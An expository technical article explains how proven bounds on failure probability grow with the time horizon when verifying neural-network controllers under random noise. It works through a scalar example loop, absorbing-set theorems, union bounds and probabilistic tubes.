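# How failure-probability bounds grow with the time horizon in stochastic neural control verification

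## The failure probability and how it grows

Stochastic neural control verification is the branch of formal verification that deals with machines controlled by a neural network and subject to random disturbances. For example, the network may hold a drone at its altitude while gusts and sensor errors disturb it at every step. No finite number of test runs can prove such a system safe, and because of the randomness, "safe" or "unsafe" is often the wrong kind of answer. A verifier, which is a program that produces a mathematical proof rather than a statistical estimate, therefore proves an upper bound on the probability of failure within a given number of steps. How useful this guarantee is depends largely on how fast the bound grows with the number of steps. A bound of one in a thousand over ten steps may grow to one in ten over a thousand steps, or it may reach 1 and guarantee nothing.

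### The closed loop as a random process

The closed loop is the system and its neural controller, treated as one random process. At each step the network turns the current state into an action, the system moves, and a fresh disturbance shifts the result. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, write this as next state = f(x) + v, where x is the present state, v is Gaussian noise, and f is a single network that can combine a learned model of the system with the controller. The noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, so the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state, which makes this a Markov process. A single step from x is simple because the next state is Gaussian with mean f(x). The difficulty comes from the shape of f and from repeating the step many times.

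A safety claim needs a safe set, the states the designer allows, and a horizon T, the number of time steps the claim covers. The failure probability is the probability that the state leaves the safe set at least once within the horizon. A trajectory that leaves at step 3 and returns at step 4 still counts as a failure.

One small system makes all of this concrete. Its state is a single number x, and without control the next state is 0.9x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons (a ReLU neuron passes positive inputs through and outputs zero for negative ones). One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output layer weights them by −0.4 and 0.4. For positive x only the first neuron is active, for negative x only the second, and in both cases the action comes out as exactly −0.4x. The closed loop is therefore

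next state = 0.5x + noise,

starting at 0 and safe while x lies between −1 and 1. Call it the scalar loop. It is deliberately easy: the loop is linear, so the state at every step has an exactly known Gaussian distribution, and any proven bound can be held up against something close to the truth. Each step multiplies the variance by 0.25 and adds 0.04. The standard deviation goes from 0.2 after one step to 0.224 after two and 0.229 after three, and settles at 0.231. In the long run, then, the boundary lies 4.33 standard deviations from the centre.

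### Leaving once, and being outside now

The failure probability differs from the marginal violation probability, which is the probability that the state is outside the safe set at a given step, regardless of what happened before. If the marginal violation probability is 0.1 at each of ten steps and violations at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If a single random draw at the start determines whether the state is outside the safe set at all ten steps or at none, the probability is 0.1. The marginals are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only marginals cannot distinguish them.

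The failure probability over the whole horizon is at least the largest of the marginal failure probabilities at each step and at most their sum. For the ten steps above, these bounds are 0.1 and 1, which are too far apart to be much help. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) uses the largest marginal as an approximation for robots moving near people, on the grounds that human motion is strongly correlated from one moment to the next. An exact answer needs conditional probabilities. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) expresses the probability of a safe trajectory as the product, over the steps, of the probability of being safe at that step given safety at all earlier ones.

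Over long horizons, the two quantities become very different. In the scalar loop, the marginal violation probability rises for a few steps and then stays at 1.49 × 10⁻⁵, while the failure probability approaches 1. A claim that a system is "unsafe with probability below 10⁻⁴ at all times" could refer to either quantity, so evaluating it requires knowing which one is meant.

### The exact recursion

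There is an exact formula for the failure probability, and it works backwards from the end of the horizon. Let V_k(x) be the probability of being outside the safe set at some step from k to T, given that the state at step k is x. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, give the recursion for a fixed controller in this form:

- V_T(x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and 0 if x is safe.
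- For every earlier step k, V_k(x) = 1 if x is unsafe; if x is safe, V_k(x) is the expected value of V_{k+1} at the next state.

After T rounds, V_0 at the starting state is the failure probability. Because the value is fixed at 1 on unsafe states, a trajectory counts as a failure from its first exit, even if it later returns to the safe set. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) presents the same idea in terms of safety instead of failure. It credits Abate and colleagues (2008) with writing safety as a product of indicators, one for each step, that drops to zero at the first violation.

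For the scalar loop with T = 2, V_2 is 0 inside the interval and 1 outside. One step earlier, V_1(x) is the probability that a Gaussian centred at 0.5x lands beyond ±1. From x = 0, leaving the interval takes a disturbance of at least five standard deviations, which has probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. From x = 1, it takes only two and a half, and the probability is 0.0062. V_0(0) averages V_1 over the possible states after the first disturbance, which gives about 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. This is more than fourteen times the one-step value, because a state that starts at the centre needs a few steps to spread out.

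The expectation makes the recursion hard to compute exactly, as *Approximate Stochastic Reachability for High Dimensional Systems* (2019) notes, and Laurenti and Lahijanian call the exact safety probability generally intractable even for simple linear systems. The first step back from the horizon gives a Gaussian tail. The second integrates that tail against another Gaussian over the safe set, and each further step adds another nested integral. Each V_k is also a function on a continuum, so the expectation must be accurate at uncountably many states. A neural controller makes the integrals harder still. With ReLU neurons, f is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off, and V_{T−1} inherits all of those kinks, which the next integral must then handle.

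In one dimension, a fine grid gets around this in practice and computes V_0 to many digits, but it does not prove the result. In *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) distinguish numerical schemes that discretise the state space, which often carry no guarantee of correctness, from formal abstractions, which have to account for the error they introduce. The grid also becomes too large as the dimension grows, since a hundred cells along each axis makes 100 cells in one dimension and 10²⁰ in ten.

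### The shape of the true curve

Even when the failure probability can't be computed, we know that it never falls as the horizon grows, because failure is permanent. Its long-run behaviour is easier to describe through the survival probability, which is one minus the failure probability. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats one step of the recursion for survival as a linear operator on functions of the state, so T steps amount to applying the operator T times. As with powers of a matrix, the largest eigenvalue, γ, dominates as T grows. Survival from a starting state x then approaches c·φ(x)·γ^T, where φ is the eigenfunction for γ and c is a constant. The paper illustrates this with a system on a grid of squares that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6 and otherwise slips to a neighbouring square or stays put. On a logarithmic scale, the survival curves from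 three different squares bend at first and then run parallel, because a safer start raises the curve without changing the eventual rate of decay.

Intuitively, the trajectories still inside the safe set settle into a fixed distribution, and from then on each step removes the same fraction of them, 1 − γ. Aurzada, Mukherjee and Zeitouni (2017), in *Persistence exponents in Markov chains*, prove geometric decay when some power of the operator is compact and the initial distribution gives weight to every part of the set. A single starting point is enough if the process can also get from anywhere in the set to anywhere else. They also give a counterexample, a linear loop with Gaussian noise on an unbounded half-line, where certain heavy-tailed initial distributions leave no single rate of decay. The scalar loop meets the conditions for geometric decay because its safe set is bounded and Gaussian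 noise can carry the state from any part of it to any other in one step.

Write δ for 1 − γ. After the first few steps the failure probability is close to 1 − (1 − δ)^T. While Tδ is small this is nearly Tδ, a straight line. Later it flattens, because fewer and fewer trajectories are left to fail, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. (All this assumes that exit stays possible from everywhere; an absorbing set inside the safe set, one that the process never leaves once it is in, would stop the curve short of 1.)

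For the scalar loop, δ is easy to estimate from Kac's 1947 result that a Markov chain's mean return time to a state is the reciprocal of that state's long-run probability (recalled in Högnäs and Jung, 2019, *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes*). Applied to the whole unsafe region, this result gives an average of one violation in about 67,000 steps. A state just past the boundary gets pulled back to around 0.5 and is outside again at the next step less than 1% of the time. First exits therefore occur at almost the same rate as violations, so δ is about 1.48 × 10⁻⁵.

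| Horizon T | Straight line, Tδ | Failure probability (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 74% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 148% | 77% |

The slope of a bound is how much it rises with each further step. Any bound with constant positive slope eventually reaches 1 and becomes vacuous, meaning that it gives no information about the failure probability. Such a bound can be excellent in the first two rows but is vacuous by the last, where the system still has almost one chance in four of having stayed safe. A loose bound becomes vacuous much sooner. *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* (Jung, 2012) proves, as an intermediate result, a bound that is linear in the horizon for any sequence of zero-mean Gaussian variables with bounded variance. With the scalar loop's numbers, its slope is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and it becomes vacuous after about 5,900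 steps, when the true failure probability is around 8%.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) guarantees survival over T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, so its bound on the failure probability is 1 − (1 − δ)^T, which never reaches 1. But δ must hold at every safe state, so the worst one sets its value. In the scalar loop, that state is the edge of the interval, where the chance of leaving at the next step is 0.0062. The failure bound therefore passes 99% before step 750, when the true failure probability is about 1%.

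The slope of the true line depends very sharply on the noise. Jung shows that for linear loops of this kind, as the noise shrinks, the logarithm of the mean exit time behaves like one over twice the long-run variance. For the scalar loop this gives an exponent of 9.375 and an exit time of about 11,800 steps, against a true value near 68,000. The theorem does not determine the factor multiplying the exponential, but the exponent matters more. Halving the noise raises it to 37.5, which gives an exit time of more than 10¹⁶ steps.

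The long-run variance matters because exits seldom come from one enormous disturbance. In the small-noise theory that Högnäs and Jung use, a path to the boundary is more likely when the sum of the squared pushes it needs is smaller. A single push of size 1 gives a sum of 1. Successive pushes of about 0.19, 0.38 and 0.75, with smaller ones before them, reach the same place with a sum of 0.75, so they are far more likely. Högnäs and Jung extend the calculation to piecewise linear maps, which are what ReLU controllers produce. If the loop returns the state to zero whenever it is within 0.2 of the centre, and has slope 0.5 beyond that, the smallest possible sum is 0.968. Exits become much rarer because small pushes near the centre no longer accumulate.

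### Four ways to bound it

There are four main methods for bounding this curve from above without knowing it. A per-step union bound, which *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) describes as a common approach, bounds the marginal violation probability at each step and adds the bounds. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A barrier certificate is a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 on unsafe states and has a proven limit on its expected increase per step. Its starting value plus T times that limit bounds the failure probability. A finite abstraction replaces the continuous system with a finite-state Markov chain, with a proven bound on the error, so that a computer can run the recursion on the chain. Propagated Gaussian mixtures approximate the distribution of the state with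 a weighted sum of Gaussians, which is updated at each step along with a proven bound on its distance from the true distribution.

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier certificates and finite abstractions both over-approximate the same backward recursion. They compare the two methods on a one-dimensional random walk with no neural network. The walk has steps of standard deviation 0.1, is safe between −1 and 1, and starts within 0.25 of the centre. Over ten steps, the true failure probability is 0.0116. The finer of their two abstractions gives an upper bound of 0.025, and their best barrier certificate gives 0.161, nearly fourteen times the true value.

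## Whether a guarantee for all time can exist

A useful guarantee for all time may exist if the failure probability levels off below 1 as the horizon grows. If the probability tends to 1 instead, every valid upper bound must also approach or pass 1, and no amount of computation will produce such a guarantee. It helps to check which case applies before choosing among these methods. The check often takes only a few lines of algebra, because the answer depends on whether the safe set contains an absorbing set, a set of states that the process stays in with probability 1 once it enters.

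### The absorbing-set theorem

Tkachev and Abate (2014) prove the central result in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* under two conditions. The safe set must be compact, which in ordinary state spaces means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The process must also be weakly continuous, which roughly means that a small change in the current state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly. A closed loop is weakly continuous if the next state is a continuous function of the current state and the noise, so ReLU and tanh networks controlling a continuous system qualify. A network that picks one of several fixed actions may not, because the action jumps where the network switches from one choice to another.

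Under these conditions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state if and only if the safe set contains no nonempty absorbing set. A process that starts in an absorbing set within the safe set stays safe forever with probability 1. Conversely, if any state has a positive chance of staying safe forever, some state has a chance of exactly 1. A loop therefore can't have, say, a 30% chance of staying safe forever from its best state.

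In the proof, let A_n be the set of states from which the process stays safe for n steps with probability 1. A_0 is the whole safe set, and A_{n+1} consists of the safe states whose next state lies in A_n with probability 1. The sets can only shrink as n grows. Their intersection is the largest absorbing set, which contains every state from which the process stays safe forever with probability 1. If there is no absorbing set, the intersection is empty. Weak continuity makes every A_n compact, and a shrinking sequence of non-empty compact sets has a point in common, so A_n must be empty for some finite n.

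This happens in the scalar loop if we replace its Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −0.6 and 0.6. A state x is certain to be safe after one step only if 0.5|x| + 0.6 is at most 1, so A_1 is the interval from −0.8 to 0.8. Two safe steps are certain only if the next state is sure to land in A_1, which requires |x| to be at most 0.4. Three safe steps would require 0.5|x| + 0.6 to be at most 0.4, which is impossible. A_3 is therefore empty, and every trajectory eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1.

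The same argument gives a rate. Tkachev and Abate write m for the smallest number of steps that no state is certain to survive, and ρ for the highest probability, over all starting states, of surviving those m steps. Since every state's probability is below 1 and some state attains the highest value, ρ is below 1 too. After m steps the survivors may be anywhere in the safe set, but from there they again survive the next m steps with probability at most ρ. The probability of surviving n steps is therefore at most

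ρ^⌊n/m⌋,

where ⌊n/m⌋ is the number of complete blocks of m steps in n.

In the example, m is 3 and the best starting state is the centre. After three steps from there, the state is 0.25w₁ + 0.5w₂ + w₃, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the successive disturbances. This sum can't exceed 1.05, so leaving through the upper boundary requires a first disturbance above 0.4, a second above 0.5 and a third above 0.55, and even those may not be enough. The probability of leaving through either boundary is 1.93 × 10⁻⁴. Hence ρ is about 0.9998, and the bound falls to one half after about 10,800 steps.

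This is an upper bound on the probability of survival, and so a lower bound on the probability of failure. It limits how long any guarantee could last, but it can't certify that a system is safe.

Applying the theorem means finding an absorbing set or ruling one out, and Tkachev and Abate know of no general automatic procedure that computes absorbing sets exactly. For finite Markov chains, however, a search over the graph of possible transitions finds the largest absorbing set, and if there is none, m is the largest number of steps separating any state from its nearest exit. For continuous systems with only approximately known transition probabilities, a verifier can replace "with probability 1" in the definition of A_n by "with probability at least 1 − ε" for a small ε. This makes the sets larger, so if they still shrink to nothing, there is no absorbing set. If they don't, there may still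 be no absorbing set, because approximate probabilities can't distinguish 1 from a number just below it, and a tiny error in the model can create or destroy an absorbing set.

### Bounded noise

When the noise has a known limit, the check is simpler and needs no probabilities. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows that some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty compact robust invariant set. No possible disturbance can push the system out of such a set. An absorbing set is slightly weaker because it allows exits that have probability zero.

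The theorem assumes that the safe set is compact and that the next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance. It also assumes that the disturbances are drawn independently from one distribution on a compact set, and that this distribution has full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of every point in the set has positive probability.

Wu and colleagues derive the absorbing set without using the shrinking sets above. They take the states with the highest probability of surviving forever and assume that this probability is positive. For any safe state, the probability of surviving forever is the average of the same probability over the possible next states, so a state can attain the maximum only if the next state also attains it with probability 1. The states that attain the maximum therefore form an absorbing set. If some disturbance could push the system out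 of this set, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out as well. Full support gives these disturbances a positive probability, which contradicts the set being absorbing. The set is therefore robustly invariant.

For the scalar loop, let the noise have any distribution with full support on [−b, b]. From the interval [−r, r], the next state can be as large as 0.5r + b, so the interval is robustly invariant if r is at least 2b. The smallest such interval, [−2b, 2b], fits inside the safe set exactly when b is at most 0.5. At b = 0.5 it is the whole safe set, [−1, 1], so failure is impossible from any safe state. At b = 0.6 the probability of surviving forever is zero, even if only one disturbance in a million exceeds 0.5, because the distribution affects only how soon failure occurs.

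Just above the threshold, failure can take an extremely long time. With uniform noise and b = 0.51, the sets A_n take six steps to become empty, and the probability of failing within six steps when starting from the centre is 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. Eventual failure is as certain as it is at b = 0.6, but the two loops are very different for almost any practical purpose.

The assumption of full support matters when the range comes from a data sheet. Suppose the data sheet gives a range of disturbances up to 0.6, but the real ones never exceed 0.5. A search for a robust invariant set with the stated range will fail, although the real loop never leaves its safe set. An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the stated limit is 0.5 but disturbances occasionally reach 0.6, the search will succeed and give a false guarantee.

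An absorbing set also makes the survival probability harder to compute. Over an infinite horizon, the backward recursion becomes an equation in which the survival probability is zero at unsafe states and, at each safe state, equals the expected survival probability at the next state. The zero function always solves this equation. Tkachev and Abate show that, under the conditions of their theorem, it is the only bounded solution exactly when there is no absorbing set. In the scalar loop with b = 0.5, any constant on [−1, 1] is a solution, so a program could return 0, 0.3 or 1 and still satisfy the equation. The true survival probability is the largest solution that doesn't exceed 1.

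In the scalar loop, either every safe state survives forever or none does. In nonlinear loops, the invariant set may cover only part of the safe set. A process that starts outside the invariant set may then enter it before leaving the safe set, and the probability that it does is a lower bound on the probability of surviving forever. Wu and colleagues base a certification procedure on this idea. *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) bounds the probability of staying safe forever from both sides.

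### Additive Gaussian noise

In the scalar loop with its original Gaussian noise, the noise can move the state any distance in a single step, so no bounded set is absorbing. The same holds in any number of dimensions whenever the loop adds unbounded noise to an otherwise bounded next state. Laurenti and Lahijanian give this as the standard case in which the probability of staying safe forever is zero. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022), which trains neural networks to serve as barrier certificates, uses the same fact to justify a finite horizon.

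A better controller can't avoid this, because the noise arrives after the controller has acted. The controller can only change the mean of the next state, which is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. A mean of 0 gives the best chance of staying between −1 and 1, but the state still leaves that range with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ at each step. So no controller, neural or otherwise, can keep the state in range for T steps with probability above (1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)^T. This limit drops to one half after about 1.2 million steps, or 34 hours at ten steps a second. A controller with action −0.9x attains the limit because it cancels the state and leaves only the noise.

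The assumption that the safe set is bounded is essential. Suppose instead that a drone only has to stay above −1, and it climbs by 0.1 per step on average, with the same Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. If it starts at 0, the probability that it ever falls to −1 is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. This bound holds because the expected value of e^(−5x), where x is the drone's height, stays the same after each step, which limits the probability that e^(−5x) ever reaches e⁵. The noise is still unbounded, but the average climb moves the drone away from the only dangerous boundary.

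The scalar loop has a failure rate δ of about 1.48 × 10⁻⁵ per step, so its failure probability reaches one half after ln 2 / δ, or about 46,800 steps. At ten steps a second, this half-life is about 78 minutes. The failure probability is about 0.9% for a one-minute mission and about 8.5% for a ten-minute mission. Whether these probabilities are acceptable depends on the mission, not on the limit of the failure probability as the horizon goes to infinity.

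Halving the noise raises the half-life to about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, or more than 400 million years at the same rate. The probability of surviving forever is still exactly zero, but for a machine that runs for ten years, the probability of failure is far too small to matter.

Tkachev and Abate's decay bound is much looser here than it could be. For the original loop, m is 1 and ρ is 1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, because the best state is the centre. The bound therefore allows a half-life of up to 1.2 million steps, about 26 times the true value. It treats every survivor as if it were back at the centre, although survivors are spread out and some are close to the boundary. The same argument works equally well with longer blocks of steps. From the centre, the scalar loop fails within two steps with probability 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, and applying this figure to every two-step block lowers the limit on the half-life to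 about 167,000 steps.

A closed loop with additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set therefore can't stay safe forever with probability 0.99. Anyone who reports such a figure has made a mistake, truncated the noise distribution, or computed a different quantity, such as the marginal violation probability at each step. A failure probability of 1% over an hour may still be correct for the same loop.

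### Noise that vanishes at a resting point

Unbounded noise doesn't always rule out survival forever. One exception is noise that shrinks to nothing as the system approaches a resting point. An actuator whose error is proportional to the command can behave this way, because a system at rest needs no command. Tkachev and Abate study the loop

next state = μx + σxξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and μ and σ are constants, with [−1, 1] as the safe set. From any state other than 0, the next state can land anywhere on the line. At 0, however, both terms vanish and the state stays put. The single point 0 is therefore an absorbing set, and the theorem guarantees that at least this one state survives forever.

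Whether the state can stay in the safe set forever from a start other than 0 depends on its average growth per step. Each step multiplies the size of the state by |μ + σξ|, so the logarithm of the size is a random walk whose average step is the expected value of log|μ + σξ|. If this average is zero or positive, the state eventually leaves the safe set from every start except 0. If it is negative, the state tends to 0 and has a positive chance of never leaving the safe set. With μ = 0, for instance, the average is negative for every σ below about 1.89. At σ = 1.5, the typical trajectory shrinks even though the variance more than doubles at each step, because a few trajectories grow very large.

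If the noise in the scalar loop has standard deviation 0.2|x| instead of 0.2, so that μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the expected value of x² at the next step is 0.29 times its present value. This makes x² a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at x² has a probability of at most x² of ever reaching 1. From x = 0.5, the loop therefore never fails with probability at least 0.75. Higher powers of |x| give better bounds as long as their expected value doesn't grow. The expected value of x⁸ falls to about 0.05 times its present value at each step, and using x⁸ raises the guarantee from the same state to 0.996.

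These trajectories survive by getting closer and closer to 0 without entering the absorbing set, since a Gaussian next state has probability zero of landing exactly on 0. In this loop, the probability of reaching an absorbing set is therefore zero from every start other than 0, far below the probability of surviving. Laurenti and Lahijanian equate the two probabilities, but they assume that transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state, which fails here at 0.

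The example also shows why the theorem needs a compact safe set. If 0 were unsafe, the safe set would exclude part of its boundary, so it would not be compact, and it would contain no absorbing set. But trajectories starting close to 0 would still have a positive chance of staying safe forever. Tkachev and Abate use this case, with μ = 0, as a counterexample.

Any additive Gaussian noise, however weak, would remove this exception. For example, if a constant vibration of standard deviation 0.001 also acts on the system, the state no longer stays at 0, and the probability of surviving forever is again zero.

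### Sensor noise and a controller with limited output

Unbounded noise can also be harmless if it reaches the state only through the controller, though it isn't always. Suppose no gusts act on the scalar loop's system, but the sensor reports x + e, where e is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The next state is then 0.9x − 0.4(x + e), which equals 0.5x − 0.4e. Since 0.4e has standard deviation 0.2, this is the same as the scalar loop, which eventually fails.

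Suppose the controller's output is now limited to between −c and c, for example by clipping. The sensor noise is still unbounded, but the size of the next state is at most 0.9|x| + c, however wrong the sensor reading is. If c is at most 0.1, a state between −1 and 1 can't leave that interval, so the safe set is absorbing and failure is impossible.

If c is above 0.1, no absorbing set remains, because a large enough sensor error can produce the action c or −c from any state. The wrong action moves a state at distance r from the centre to a distance of 0.9r + c, which is greater than r for every r up to 1. The outermost state of any proposed absorbing set can therefore leave it. At c = 0.4, the size of the original controller's action at the boundary, no state is certain to survive three steps.

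With Gaussian sensor noise and clipped output, a guarantee for all time depends on whether the system would stay safe under the worst sequence of actions the controller could output. This requires a system that is fairly stable without control. If the uncontrolled system multiplied the state by 1.1 instead of 0.9, an outward action would increase the distance from the centre at every state, and no limit on the output, however tight, would create an absorbing set. A tight limit also leaves the controller less able to correct real disturbances. If bounded gusts of size up to b also act on the system, the interval stays absorbing only if c + b is at most 0.1. Gaussian gusts of any strength make failure certain again in the long run.

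## Adding up the failure probability of each step

Where no absorbing set exists, a guarantee needs a finite horizon. The simplest method is to bound the risk of a single step and add that bound up over T steps. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of single-step risk. For the scalar loop, three valid choices give bounds that become vacuous after about 80, 161 and 67,000 steps.

### The sum and the product

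The union bound follows from counting the steps up to T at which the state is outside the safe set. The expected count is the sum of the marginal violation probabilities at each step. Every trajectory that fails has a count of at least 1, so the failure probability can't exceed the expected count. If each marginal probability is at most p, the failure probability is at most pT.

The sum equals the failure probability times the average number of unsafe steps in a failing trajectory, so this average determines how loose the bound is. In the scalar loop, a trajectory that leaves the safe set is almost always back inside one step later. Over a thousand steps, the average is close to 1, so the sum of the exact marginals is close to the true failure probability. If failing trajectories spent seven steps outside on average, the sum would be seven times the true failure probability.

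The product form follows the survivors instead. Suppose that from every safe state, the probability of leaving at the next step is at most p. A trajectory that is still safe then survives the next step with probability at least 1 − p, whatever its history. It survives all T steps with probability at least (1 − p)^T, so the failure probability is at most

1 − (1 − p)^T.

A bound on the marginals is not enough to justify the product form. Suppose a timer picks one of ten steps at random, and the system is unsafe at exactly that step. The marginal violation probability is 0.1 at each step, so the product form would give 0.65, but the system always fails. The exit probability is 1 from the state in which the timer is about to go off, so the only valid p is 1.

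The scalar loop is an exception because its states at different steps are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. For such variables, Šidák's inequality (1967) shows that the probability of all of them staying within symmetric limits is at least the product of the separate probabilities. One minus the product of the exact per-step probabilities is therefore a valid upper bound on the failure probability. At 100,000 steps this bound is 77%, which matches the true value, while the sum gives 149%. A neural controller usually makes the state non-Gaussian, so the inequality no longer applies.

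For the same p, the product form is lower than the sum pT by at most (pT)²/2. It gives about 0.00995 when pT is 0.01, 0.095 when pT is 0.1, and 0.63 when pT is 1. If the failure probability must be a few percent or less, the product form therefore gives almost no improvement, and reducing p is more useful.

### Three per-step numbers for the scalar loop

One option is to truncate the noise. The loop can't fail while every disturbance stays within 0.5, so failure requires at least one disturbance larger than that. This is 2.5 standard deviations, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.0124 at each step. Adding this up over T steps gives a bound of 0.0124T, which passes 1 at step 81. The rest of the proof needs no probability, so a verifier built for bounded disturbances can do it. However, the method counts every large disturbance as a failure, although one of size 0.6 is harmless when the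 state is near 0 or when it pushes a state near the boundary back towards the centre.

The worst one-step exit probability gives a tighter bound. It is 0.0062 and occurs at the edge of the interval. This is half the previous figure because only disturbances in one direction lead out from there. The summed bound becomes vacuous just after step 161. At step 161 the product form gives 63%, but the true failure probability is about 0.24%. The simplest barrier certificate, a function that is 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones, uses the same one-step probability.

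Summing the exact marginals gives a much tighter bound. The marginals settle at 1.49 × 10⁻⁵ within a few steps, so their sum reaches 1 only near step 67,000. The long-run marginal is more than 400 times smaller than the worst one-step exit probability because the state is rarely near the boundary.

| Per-step number | Value | Longest horizon with a bound of 1% or less | Vacuous near | What the verifier must know |
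|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise beyond 0.5 | 0.0124 | None | 80 steps | The noise distribution and an invariant set |
| Worst one-step exit | 0.0062 | 1 step | 161 steps | The noise distribution and the next-state mean at every safe state |
| Exact marginals | up to 0.0000149 | About 670 steps | 67,000 steps | The distribution of the state at every step |

The marginals in the last row are the hardest information to get. For a linear loop with Gaussian noise, deriving them takes two lines of algebra, but for a neural loop the exact distribution has no formula. A verifier has to approximate it and add the approximation error to every term, as the method of propagated Gaussian mixtures does. The marginals also depend on the loop's starting state, whereas the other two numbers hold for every starting state in the safe set.

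This difference has a limited effect because a bad start raises the sum only once. If the scalar loop starts at the edge, x = 1, the first four marginals add up to about 0.0067, and after that the sum grows by the same 1.49 × 10⁻⁵ per step as before. The worst-step bound adds nearly 0.0067 at every step, as if the state returned to the edge each time.

### Correlated steps

The union bound suits the scalar loop because the loop halves its state at every step, so the effect of a violation soon fades. Slower loops stay in violation for longer, which weakens the bound. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) explains that the sum ignores the correlation between steps, so it becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) finds the same effect when a planner places its checkpoints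 too densely along a robot's path.

Suppose the scalar loop describes a continuous process observed once a second, and the verifier starts checking it 69 times a second. Each new step multiplies the state by about 0.99, and the long-run standard deviation is still 0.231. The sum of the marginals rises 69-fold, to about 0.001 per second. The true failure rate rises only to roughly 0.00014 per second, because the more frequent checks catch brief exits that the slower ones missed. With still more frequent checks, the true rate levels off near 0.0002 while the sum grows without limit. A union bound over steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the step length, and it can't be used directly in continuous time.

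The looseness of the union bound also affects controller design. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows two separate effects in a numerical example: the bound understates the safety of a given controller, and optimising with it produces a controller that performs worse than the safety requirement demands.

### Fixing the total and widening the tube

So far we have fixed the safe set and let the failure probability grow. We can instead fix the total failure probability, say at 0.01, and calculate how wide a band around the noise-free trajectory must be to contain the state. If we divide the 0.01 equally among the T steps, each step may fail with probability at most 0.01/T. The resulting band is called a reachable tube or probabilistic tube. The state stays inside it for the whole horizon with probability at least 0.99.

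For the scalar loop, truncation gives one such tube. If every disturbance stays within b, the state stays in the invariant interval from −2b to 2b. The exact marginals give a narrower tube for the same total.

| Horizon T | Failure allowed per step | Half-width from truncated noise | Half-width from exact marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.56 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.77 | 1.02 |
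| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.96 | 1.13 |

A horizon a thousand times longer requires a tube only about 50% wider, because the probability that a Gaussian variable lands more than z standard deviations from its mean falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). Making this probability T times smaller adds about 2 ln T to z², so z grows with the square root of log T.

The truncated tube is wider by a factor of 1.73 because it allows for the largest disturbance in the same direction at every step. Its width comes from summing the sizes of the disturbances, whereas the width of the marginals comes from summing variances. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* proves that such a worst-case calculation is never tighter than one that treats the accumulated noise as a whole. The gap is much larger in slow loops. If each step keeps 0.99 of the state, the long-run factor is about 14.

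The same paper turns tubes into safety proofs by a method called set erosion. The verifier shrinks the safe set by the half-width of the tube and then checks that the noise-free loop stays inside what is left. This check is deterministic, so any existing tool for deterministic systems can perform it. For a loop with one state variable and a noise level σ, the half-width at step t is

√(2Ψ ln(2T/δ)), with Ψ = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(t−1))),

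where δ is the total failure probability and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loop, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. The noise need not be Gaussian, but its tails must fall at least as fast as Gaussian ones.

In the scalar loop, L is 0.5 and the formula gives a half-width of 0.90 for ten steps and 1.24 for 10,000. Because the formula uses only σ and L, it certifies a failure probability of 1% for just 58 steps when the safe set is fixed at ±1, compared with about 670 steps using the exact marginals.

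### When the tube may widen

The tube can widen as long as there is room around the noise-free trajectory. A longer horizon has almost no drawback for a drone that flies ten metres from the nearest wall. The same is true while the designer can still choose the width of a corridor or the margin around an obstacle.

A fixed safe set limits how far the tube can widen. In the scalar loop, the tube from the exact marginals fills the interval from −1 to 1 at about step 670. Beyond that point, the risk per step can't fall below 1.49 × 10⁻⁵, so the total grows linearly. Keeping the total at 1% for 10,000 steps, a horizon fifteen times longer, would require either a safe set of ±1.13 or an 11% cut in the noise's standard deviation, from 0.2 to 0.177.

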